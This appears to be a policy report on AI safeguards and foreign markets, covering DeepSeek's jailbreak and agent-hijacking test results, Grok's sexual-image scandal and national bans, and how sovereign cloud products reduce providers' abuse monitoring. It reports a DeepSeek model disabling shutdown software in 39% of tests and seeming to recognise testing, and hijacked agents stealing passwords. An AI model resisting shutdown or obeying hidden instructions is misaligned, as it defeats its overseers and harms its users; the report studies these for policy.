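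CAISI's September 2025 study of DeepSeek measured safeguards directly. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow such instructions. Some hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails or stole their own user's passwords in the simulations.

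The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used the study to promote American products. Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This promotion is a reason to want independent tests, though a gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to come from presentation alone. The gpt-oss results also suggest that open-weight models don't have to be weak at refusing requests, at least until someone removes their safeguards.

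DeepSeek's models seem to have improved since then. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with members from Tsinghua University, found that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in tests that included blackmail and access to dangerous tools. It still disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned of an imminent shutdown, but in only 2% when told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The tests cover how the model behaves while doing a job as an agent, so they do not show whether it now refuses harmful requests more often.

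### What Chinese developers promise and how they respond

The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The signers agreed to assess severe risks before release and to hold back a model if they could not reduce those risks enough. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments that include testing models for dangerous behaviour. If Anthropic's results are right, the release of GLM-5.3 is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, unless Zhipu judged the risks very differently.

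Outsiders have little published evidence to check the promises against. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for only 31, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch. The companies may have tested many others privately, and the count includes old and small models that posed little danger.

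DeepSeek has partly answered the criticism of its refusals. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, its researchers acknowledged that open models are easier to jailbreak than a service with added controls, and they advised companies that run the models to add such controls themselves. A test of the bare model can therefore understate the safety of a product built on it. This defence works for a bank that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but not for a customer that intends harm, because that customer will not add the controls.

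### Why buyers choose these models

The House committees examined documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the programming tool Cursor, and concluded that cost, customization and near-leading performance were driving adoption. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that companies reselling Amazon's services also named cost control and customization as the attractions of open models.

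In Amazon's tests, a programming task cost an average of $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Claude Opus 5.5's, so the same task would cost about $14 with Claude. Kimi completed 58.6% of the tasks and Claude 85.3%, so the cost per completed task would be roughly $2.70 for Kimi and $16.50 for Claude. A company with a lot of routine programming to do therefore has a strong reason to choose Kimi that has nothing to do with its refusals.

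Chinese models have not always been cheaper. In CAISI's 2025 study, one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, yet DeepSeek's downloads were rising steeply. This may be partly because companies have more control over a downloaded model. They can fine-tune it on their own data, and no provider can withdraw it. Two restrictions made this benefit clear: the US order that took Anthropic's newest models away from foreigners in June 2026, and Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies, which can run a downloaded model without anyone's approval.

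Poor resistance to hijacking is a defect for these customers because it exposes their own passwords and data. Several governments have banned DeepSeek from official devices for security reasons. DeepSeek reached the top of OpenRouter with a model that was safer in some respects than its predecessors, so its popularity evidently did not come from weaker safeguards.

However, the companies in this evidence are American and do ordinary work. A police agency that wanted a model for tracking dissidents would probably not explain its choice to a congressional committee. Criminals do use these models. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker who broke into several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Low cost and anonymity might have mattered to the attacker as much as weak refusals. Security engineers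 also have a legitimate reason to prefer a permissive model, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

### Whether American developers loosened anything else

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss and also loosened its usage policy for the models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it published them under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, and a separate usage policy. That policy required only that users obey the law and omitted the list of banned uses that applies to ChatGPT. A foreign government ministry could therefore use gpt-oss for mass surveillance without breaking OpenAI's terms if its country's laws permitted it.

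OpenAI could have kept the list. Amazon's licence for Ergo has a detailed acceptable use policy, which bans fraud and attacks on other people's systems and requires human oversight of important decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. Amazon competed with the same Chinese developers without dropping its written rules. OpenAI may have thought rules it could not enforce were pointless, or wanted terms as simple as those of its rivals, but it hasn't said which. Its short policy applied to everyone, not only to the swing states OpenAI hoped to attract.

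So far, the contest has led American developers to give up control only of weaker models. The altered gpt-oss fell short of o3, and OpenAI and Anthropic still keep their strongest models on services they control. If Chinese open models catch up with the best closed ones, American developers will find it harder to win over foreign governments with a downloadable model weaker than their best.

Chinese models may also become less freely available. According to the House committees, some of their new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it does, foreign buyers will lose some of their best alternatives, and American companies will have less reason to match Chinese developers' terms.

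## Grok: looser refusals and the countries that blocked it

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, advertised its chatbot Grok as refusing less than its rivals, while most large American developers promote theirs as safe. In January 2026, three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok because people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. xAI had chosen looser refusals for all its users long before then, so the case is weak evidence about what providers concede to win foreign sales. It is better evidence about whether foreign governments can make a provider tighten its safeguards, and whether people in other countries benefit when the provider does.

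### What Grok would do that its rivals refused

When xAI introduced Grok in November 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, an account of the scandal by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says the chatbot began as an "anti-woke" novelty. xAI later added a "spicy" mode for sexual content to Grok's image and video generator.

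In January, a user of X, Musk's social network, could reply to someone's photo with a short request, and Grok would publicly post a version showing that person in a bikini or lingerie. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots all refused similar requests from Reuters reporters that month.

xAI had few people to anticipate such misuse. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that reportedly put its safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A lawsuit against xAI claims that the company failed to install "industry-standard guardrails".

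### How many images

Published figures range from thousands of images to millions, partly because researchers counted different things.

Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that AI Forensics, a European research group, collected 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from late December, along with about 20,000 images that Grok had made. Slightly more than half of the images showed people in minimal clothing. This is the proportion in one week's sample, not the total number of such images that Grok made.

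The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. The figure for children depends on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, which is more definite than the method allows, since the researchers had to judge ages by appearance and legal definitions differ between countries. But even a much lower figure would mean that Grok's refusals had failed on a large scale.

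### Three governments block Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia followed within a day. Malaysia's regulator had already warned X, but the company's protections relied largely on users reporting images after Grok made them, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January and treated Grok's undressing feature as a cybercrime.

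All three governments restored access within about three weeks, on somewhat different terms:

- *The Philippines, 21 January.* The country's cybercrime agency said xAI had promised to change Grok "specifically for the local market", according to Black Belt News Network. The local version would have no image manipulation and no pornography. Darang (2026), in *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions*, reports that several agencies carried out a technical assessment. The cybercrime agency would keep monitoring the app, according to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026).
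- *Malaysia, 23 January.* The regulator lifted its block after meeting X's representatives. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes its statement that X had confirmed "the required security measures".
- *Indonesia, 1 February.* X sent the communications minister a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter enforcement and a procedure for handling incidents. The ministry called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and said it could restore the ban, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

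These governments got quick answers after blocking Grok, although the company had not satisfied Malaysia's earlier warnings. Their countries have more than 400 million people combined, and a government loses little by blocking one chatbot when its citizens can use others. But the governments accepted promises they had only days or weeks to check. Malaysia's statement relies on X's confirmation, and neither the Malaysian nor the Indonesian announcement describes an independent test before access returned.

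### What changed, and where

The table lists X's main changes, as described in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* and X's announcement, along with the promises to the Philippines and Indonesia.

| Change | When | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Only paying users could have Grok alter images on X | About 9 January | Worldwide |
| Grok's account on X would no longer alter photos to show real people in revealing clothing | 14 January | Worldwide |
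| Grok on X would no longer generate new images of real people in bikinis or underwear | 14 January | Only where such images are illegal |
| Grok would lose all image manipulation and exclude pornography | Promised by 21 January | The Philippines |
| X would strengthen safeguards and limit some features | Promised by 1 February | Promised to Indonesia; wider reach unclear |

The first change limited who could make the pictures but not what Grok would make. The second tightened Grok's refusals, and it protected people even in countries whose governments had done nothing. It came four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. However, the attorney general of California, xAI's home state, also announced an investigation on 14 January. Foreign governments therefore contributed to the worldwide change, but nobody outside X can tell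 whether their pressure would have been enough without California's.

The third change applied only in certain countries. The California effect is weak here because a company that knows roughly where its users are can easily switch on a filter for one country. OpenAI's plans for national versions of ChatGPT depend on the same flexibility. Regulators don't necessarily object. Ofcom noted in its announcement, reposted in nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, that platforms can protect British users without changing what people elsewhere see. In May 2026 X made a similar local commitment on terrorist content, agreeing to withhold certain accounts in the UK. Ofcom (2026) said that if X met its targets, the package would give British users "some of the strongest protections on X globally".

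Filtering by country works better for some harms than others. If a country bans a type of post, hiding it from readers there achieves most of the law's purpose. But someone who makes a fake undressed image may live in a different country from the victim. Under the third rule, X blocks requests based on the user's location, so a man in a country without a law against such images could still ask Grok to generate one of a Malaysian woman in her underwear. The filter would protect her from that request only if it applied to him too.

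### Whether the restrictions held

Reuters tested Grok in the second half of January. Reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often warning Grok that the person had not consented. In the first round, around the time of X's announcement, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). About two weeks later, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%), a drop small enough to be chance. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped posting such images, but the chatbot still made them when users asked it directly.

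The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated the finding in October without saying when the tests were done, so readers could easily mistake it for a new result. The tests show that the January restrictions had large gaps at first, but are too old to show how Grok behaves now.

Ofcom has run a longer check, for which its staff planned to examine X and Grok in February and March using accounts and devices that Ofcom controls, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). By October, Ofcom had published no finding on whether X had met its duties. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, named X as a company that "has changed". His remark is weak evidence that the image filters work, because he gave no figures for Grok and X had by then also changed how it handled terrorist content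 and pornography.

### The British and European inquiries

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site, but Ofcom (2026) said it was unlikely to do this routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression.

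British law also covered only part of the problem. The Online Safety Act regulates what users share with one another, so it applies to images that Grok posts on X. It generally does not apply to an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web, unless the image is pornographic. Ofcom therefore could not investigate whether xAI's separate Grok app created illegal images. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, opened its own inquiry into X and xAI in February. On 6 February it became a crime in Britain to create such images or ask for them.

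According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the case is still open. Ofcom has narrowed it to illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said it would assess whether X properly examined and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December, and the US government was pressing it to enforce its platform rules less strictly.

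The EU meanwhile wrote a rule for the whole industry. Since 2 December, providers may not sell AI systems in the EU unless they have adequate safeguards against making sexual images of people without consent, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The rule's effect depends on enforcement, and *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

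The Asian governments received a concession within days but had little ability to verify it. Britain and the EU can demand internal documents and run their own tests, but after at least ten months neither had decided whether X broke the law.

### Saudi Arabia and other customers

xAI had already found a large foreign partner. In November 2025 it agreed with HUMAIN, the Saudi state-owned AI company, to build a data centre of about 500 megawatts in the kingdom and to make Grok available across the country. These headline terms concern computing power and distribution. They leave open whether Saudi ministries must follow xAI's ordinary usage policy, and whether xAI could cut off an agency that broke it.

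Grok's loose limits on sexual images probably did not attract the Saudi government, which bans pornography. Such a government may want a chatbot that refuses more requests about sex and about its rulers. It might still value a supplier with few objections to how the state uses AI, but a company's tolerance for crude images does not show that it would tolerate surveillance, and evidence of that would have to come from the contract.

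The scandal interrupted xAI's consumer business for five days in the Philippines and about three weeks in Indonesia. Its effect on contracts is harder to establish because banks and ministries rarely announce that they have ruled out a supplier. It did not deter the Pentagon, whose head, Pete Hegseth, announced on the day Ofcom opened its case that the department would use Grok. But the Pentagon is part of xAI's home government, and a ministry in another country that has to answer to its own regulators might have decided differently.

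### Competition for users rather than foreign buyers

Grok's safeguards became stricter in January. Its looser refusals had been part of its appeal since 2023, so xAI did not loosen its safeguards to win the Saudi agreement or any other known foreign sale. Rival models were available, but they were stricter, and xAI used Grok's permissiveness to stand out.

Vergnolle attributes Grok's missing guardrails to speed, edginess and "market value", and cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. If any of this is right, competition did weaken a safeguard, but the competition was for attention and investment worldwide. Foreign markets have a much clearer link to the tightening of Grok's safeguards. X and xAI made specific promises to Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines while those countries were blocking Grok, and each government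 then restored access.

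## What foreign buyers ask for and whether safeguards win sales

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted as regulators when they blocked Grok to protect people who had never agreed to appear in its pictures. Governments and companies that buy AI for their own use mostly ask instead for control over where their data goes, who can read it and who can switch the system off. Providers sell them products labelled "sovereign", some of which make it harder for the provider to notice or stop misuse, even though its usage policy stays the same.

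### What providers sell as sovereign AI

Meinhardt and colleagues sort the sovereign cloud products of Microsoft, Google and Amazon into three tiers:

- *Provider-operated clouds with extra controls.* The American company owns and runs the cloud, but keeps data in the region and may let customers hold their own encryption keys.
- *Partner-operated clouds.* A local company runs the American technology and controls administrators' access to it. In France, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the defence company Thales, does this with Google's technology, and a French joint venture called Bleu does it with Microsoft's.
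- *Disconnected clouds.* The equipment stands on the customer's premises or in another secure site, with no link to the provider's global network. Most buyers are defence and intelligence agencies or operators of critical infrastructure.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud combines features of the first two tiers. Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, but only staff who live in the EU operate it. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Froman calls such products "quasi-sovereign" and suggests they may be as close as American allies get to true digital sovereignty.

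OpenAI sells local access to its models rather than ownership of them, and customers cannot inspect or modify them. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that American sovereign products often "reconfigure" dependence instead of ending it. Their institute at Stanford has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers consults for Google, but the conclusion is unfavorable to the donors.

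### How each feature changes what a provider can see

Suppose a police agency uses a hosted model to compile profiles of journalists from their public posts. On an ordinary service, a filter checks each request as it arrives. The provider also stores requests, often for 30 days, and searches them for patterns of abuse. Its staff can read flagged requests, and it can close the account. Sovereign products affect these checks in different ways.

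A provider can offer *in-country hosting* and still monitor for abuse. Microsoft, for example, stores its abuse-monitoring data in the region the customer chooses.

*Customer-held keys* prevent the provider from reading the agency's stored files. But a model normally has to work on readable text, so the provider can still access live requests and use a filter to check and refuse them during processing.

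*Zero data retention* means that the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them, so the filter checks each request on its own. A request to summarise one journalist's posts looks harmless, and only a record of a hundred such requests would reveal a watch list.

When a customer's system is disconnected, the provider receives no information from it unless someone carries the data out of the building. A filter can still run on the customer's machines, but it cannot alert the provider.

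Microsoft warns customers that its abuse detection "may be less accurate" without human review. Large customers could already avoid some checks on ordinary services. According to a 2025 version of Google's documentation, its prompt logging for abuse applied only to customers without invoiced accounts, and those customers could ask for an exemption. A ministry would probably pay by invoice, so it would have avoided this logging without buying a sovereign service.

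Buyers have sound reasons to want these features. A hospital may have a legal duty to keep patients' records in the country, and any log a provider keeps could be stolen. Foreign customers also worry about who else might read the logs. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* observed that Anthropic's 30-day retention period matched the timetable of a White House scheme for sharing new models with the government. As a result, it said, buyers had come to link "safety monitoring" with "potential government visibility", though Forrester did not report that Anthropic had shared customers' data.

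### Three products compared

OpenAI began processing requests inside the UAE in August 2026, making it one of only three regions with that option, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. The service first offered only GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* now lists GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but none of the newer GPT-6 models. Only the work done on AI chips has to stay in the country, so steps such as extracting text from a PDF or routing a request may happen elsewhere.

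According to OpenAI, customers who connect their own software to its models can store data in regions outside the United States only if they are approved for reduced abuse monitoring and sign a contract amendment on retention. Both standard settings for reduced monitoring keep prompts and answers out of the logs that OpenAI uses to detect abuse. In Europe, OpenAI also accepts two other settings under which it can retain content. Storing data in the UAE requires a further approval, but OpenAI does not say whether this is a check for misuse.

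OpenAI can still detect some misuse. It scans images for child sexual abuse and retains suspected cases for human review. It can also withdraw a customer's privacy settings for a particular model, after notifying the customer in writing, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Staff could then read flagged content. This could catch a group developing a weapon, but only if OpenAI has some reason for suspicion, and the notice gives the customer a chance to change its behaviour.

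Google's air-gapped cloud runs on the customer's premises with no internet access. According to Google, a customer downloads the software elsewhere and carries it in on a portable drive. Singapore's government technology agency and its Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves the police, were among the first to adopt Google's Gemini models on its on-premises cloud, SC Media reported. Under the product's published terms, Google's list of prohibited uses still applies. Customers can use generative models through its platform only in installations that Google operates, and they may not download the models. A customer who disables a safety filter, where the service permits this, is solely responsible for the output.

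The terms let Google suspend its AI services immediately if it suspects that a customer is copying a model, building a competing product or breaking the age restrictions. These grounds mostly protect Google's technology. Surveillance is not among them, although the main contract may cover it.

Microsoft's disconnected version gives the customer more control. In *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, Phillips (2026) describes large models running on the customer's own hardware, with the management software also on site. Microsoft offers the models to "qualified customers", which implies some vetting, and provides updates and support. Phillips promises "customer-owned policies" and mentions no monitoring for misuse.

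| Check | OpenAI's programming service in the UAE | Google's air-gapped cloud | Microsoft's disconnected cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits on use | Yes | Yes | Presumably Microsoft's general terms |
| Automatic check of each request | Yes | On site, but the customer may be able to disable some filters | Not described |
| Search for patterns across requests | Limited, because the logs exclude content | Not by Google from outside | Not by Microsoft from outside |
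| Staff review of flagged text | Only in exceptional cases | Not from outside | Not from outside |
| Cutting off service | OpenAI can close the account | Someone on site would have to act | Microsoft could withhold updates and support |

Among these products, OpenAI's condition for regional storage is the clearest sign that foreign demand reduces monitoring. OpenAI can keep its ordinary logs for an American customer who stores data in the United States but not for one who stores it in Japan, probably because central logs would break the promise to keep content in the region. Microsoft keeps its abuse records locally, which suggests OpenAI could have avoided this. But American customers can also ask OpenAI for zero data retention, so OpenAI did not create a weaker standard just for foreigners.

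### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Customers and a competitor pushed Anthropic to change its monitoring in 2026. When it released Fable 5 in June, it required customers to let it keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. It argued that serious misuse can span many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and immediately discarding it is not enough.

Many customers in regulated industries objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two companies' policies. Anthropic dropped its requirement early in September, less than three months after it took effect, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

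The headline overstates the change, since the 30-day rule remains the default. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, only eligible customers of the Fable models can get a temporary exemption, and only for internal business use. Live filters still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, which is meant to last until a new system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready.

That system and OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, both try to detect patterns without letting the provider's staff read the text. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives the category and severity of each alert and can decide whether to act. Anthropic's system sends alerts directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

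Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch stolen passwords or a dishonest trader. It would not work against misuse by a police agency itself, because the alert would go to the people responsible. Anthropic's automated systems would still run, but its examples of what they look for are hacking, biological weapons and stolen credentials, not surveillance.

By Anthropic's own reasoning, the temporary exemption means it will miss some misuse, so the exemption loosened a safeguard. A rival's offer probably contributed. Developing the new system with more than 100 customers must have taken Anthropic longer than the two or three weeks between the announcements, but it could have granted the exemption in that time. The link to foreign sales is weak. The banks Anthropic names, such as Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo, are American, as are most of the other companies, so the public evidence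 suggests that the competition was largely in Anthropic's home market.

### What tenders and bans reward

Public procurement rules are better evidence of demand than advertising because they determine who can win a contract. France's SecNumCloud standard, which S3NS and Bleu sought to meet, is meant to keep data under European law. The European Commission went further in October 2025 with a framework that scores bidders for a sovereign cloud tender worth up to €180 million under eight headings, including legal jurisdiction, supply chain, technology and security. Bidders earn no points for policing how the Commission uses the service.

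Public bodies can use the EU's model clauses for buying AI to require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight from suppliers of high-risk systems. These clauses protect citizens as well as the buyer. For example, if an official must be able to overrule a benefits algorithm, that official may prevent an unjust decision. The clauses are voluntary, and they put the public body in charge of oversight rather than giving the supplier a veto over how the body uses the system.

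Government bans on DeepSeek in 2025 show what can lose a supplier business. The main grounds were these:

- *Italy.* The data protection authority blocked the chatbot in January because it found the company's answers about its use of personal data inadequate.
- *Taiwan.* The government told public agencies not to use DeepSeek, citing the risk that information would leak or cross the border.
- *Australia.* In February, the Home Affairs department ordered the removal of DeepSeek's products from government devices as an unacceptable security risk.
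- *South Korea.* The privacy regulator had new downloads suspended in February over the handling of personal data. They resumed in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy terms.
- *Czech Republic.* In July, the government barred public bodies from using DeepSeek's services because the Chinese state might gain access to their data.

All five governments acted over data and security concerns, not because DeepSeek answers dangerous questions. The Czech cybersecurity agency exempted DeepSeek's open models if an organisation ran them locally without contacting the company's servers. Running a model this way keeps data from the developer, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring use. The bans support the claim that safeguards win sales, but only for safeguards that protect the buyer. They also reflect distrust of the Chinese state, which better encryption alone would not remove.

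### What buyers tell researchers

A choice experiment would test demand more directly. A researcher could show procurement officials pairs of AI systems that differ in price, quality, data location and the supplier's right to suspend service, and ask which they would buy. The researcher could then estimate how much quality or money officials would give up for each safeguard. No published experiment of this kind appears to exist for foreign government buyers of AI.

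A study described by the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school examined what Chinese companies wrote about AI in their annual reports. Many hesitated to adopt AI at first, then sped up once DeepSeek became available. Firms that avoided foreign AI but favoured domestic models often used terms related to data, and the study found that cost had not been the obstacle. This suggests that data security influences buyers outside the United States. But annual reports are an imperfect guide to motives. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sell to China, so a company that could not easily buy ChatGPT might present its lack of choice as caution about data.

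Providers' own evidence is weaker. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, and published praise from customers who had helped design its product. An OpenAI executive quoted by tbreak said the company was giving eligible UAE customers "greater control over where AI workloads are executed", but this does not show how many customers had asked for it. Both companies know their customers well, but neither has a reason to publicise a buyer who asked for fewer rules.

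Prices are more informative because buyers have to pay them. OpenAI charges programmers 10% more to use regional endpoints, which process data locally, with its newer models. If customers keep paying, they value local processing at least that much, though the law requires some of them to use it.

### Buyers who do want limits

In an organisation with thousands of employees, a safeguard that limits the buyer can also protect it, because managers often want limits on their own staff. Companies told Anthropic that they already monitored employees for insider threats and wanted help doing the same with AI agents. Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* reports Google's claim that its on-premises models filter harmful content automatically, so Google evidently expects some customers to value refusals.

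Buyers also want providers to limit who else gets access. European institutions, for example, wanted access themselves but wanted other users to be strictly vetted. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that at a European Parliament hearing in July 2026, the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak asked what Anthropic was doing to ensure that its model "doesn't fall into the wrong hands". Lucilla Sioli, who heads the EU's AI Office, said the Commission's planned blueprint would matter for how providers choose trusted users.

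| Who the safeguard restrains | Evidence that buyers want it |
|---|---|
| Thieves, hackers and foreign authorities seeking the buyer's data | Strong: tenders, bans and higher prices |
| The buyer's own staff | Moderate: model clauses, requests for staff monitoring, and vendors' claims |
| Other customers, such as criminals | Moderate: demands from European officials |
| The buyer as an institution | Very little, and Israel's cloud contract excluded it |

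A buyer can want a filter that stops its employees from using AI for surveillance and still object if a foreign company uses the same filter to restrict the buyer itself. Whether it objects depends on who can switch the filter off, and sovereign products increasingly give customers that control.

Some democratic governments might welcome a supplier's ban on certain uses, for example to restrain a future government or to reassure voters. But a legislature can impose such limits by law without relying on an American company, and a law also binds the government's other suppliers. Demand for limits on the state may therefore exist without appearing in procurement.

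### The power to cut off service as a liability

American strategists have presented control over foreign customers' AI as an advantage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that exporting AI would give Washington more visibility into AI development abroad and "a lever to deny adversaries access". That lever can be a safeguard against a hostile army or a criminal group, but Washington's June 2026 order against foreign users of Anthropic's models showed allies that it could also be used on them.

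After the order against Anthropic, Dutch MEP Dirk Gotink told the July hearing that the transatlantic partnership was "not as solid as we always expected". The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* predicts that Europe will gradually move national security data to its own systems while businesses keep using American ones. It cites the June decision by France's domestic intelligence agency to replace the American software company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, and a similar change by Germany's domestic intelligence agency. The order is unlikely to have caused the French decision, because choosing such a supplier takes longer than a few weeks, but it probably made later decisions of this kind easier to justify.

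Chinese developers also benefit when access to American models looks unreliable. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* argued that it would be hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones "might vanish overnight". An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it*, similarly argued that governments turn to sovereign AI when access looks revocable, although it also called trust America's main advantage. Both pieces make arguments, and neither measures how many buyers have switched.

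Independence from American AI is hard to achieve. Froman compared about $47 billion of European investment in AI infrastructure with at least $650 billion that American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. American officials are also discouraging it. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg of the State Department called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" as he announced that 35 countries had signed an American-led declaration. Some of these partners are joining the American project while also building alternatives.

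A buyer can lose service because the US government orders it, because the supplier loses interest or because the buyer has broken the rules. OpenAI's decision to shelve its Stargate UK data-centre project shows that suppliers can withdraw for commercial reasons. Only a cutoff for breaking the rules is a safeguard against misuse by the customer. Microsoft imposed one when it suspended part of its service to Israel's Unit 8200.

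A contract can protect a buyer from government-ordered suspension and still let the supplier suspend service for abuse. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe, but that promise need not stop them from suspending a customer who uses their cloud for mass surveillance. Israel's Nimbus contract rules out suspension for abuse as well. A disconnected installation doesn't allow such a clear distinction, because it will keep running both when the US government objects and when the supplier discovers abuse.
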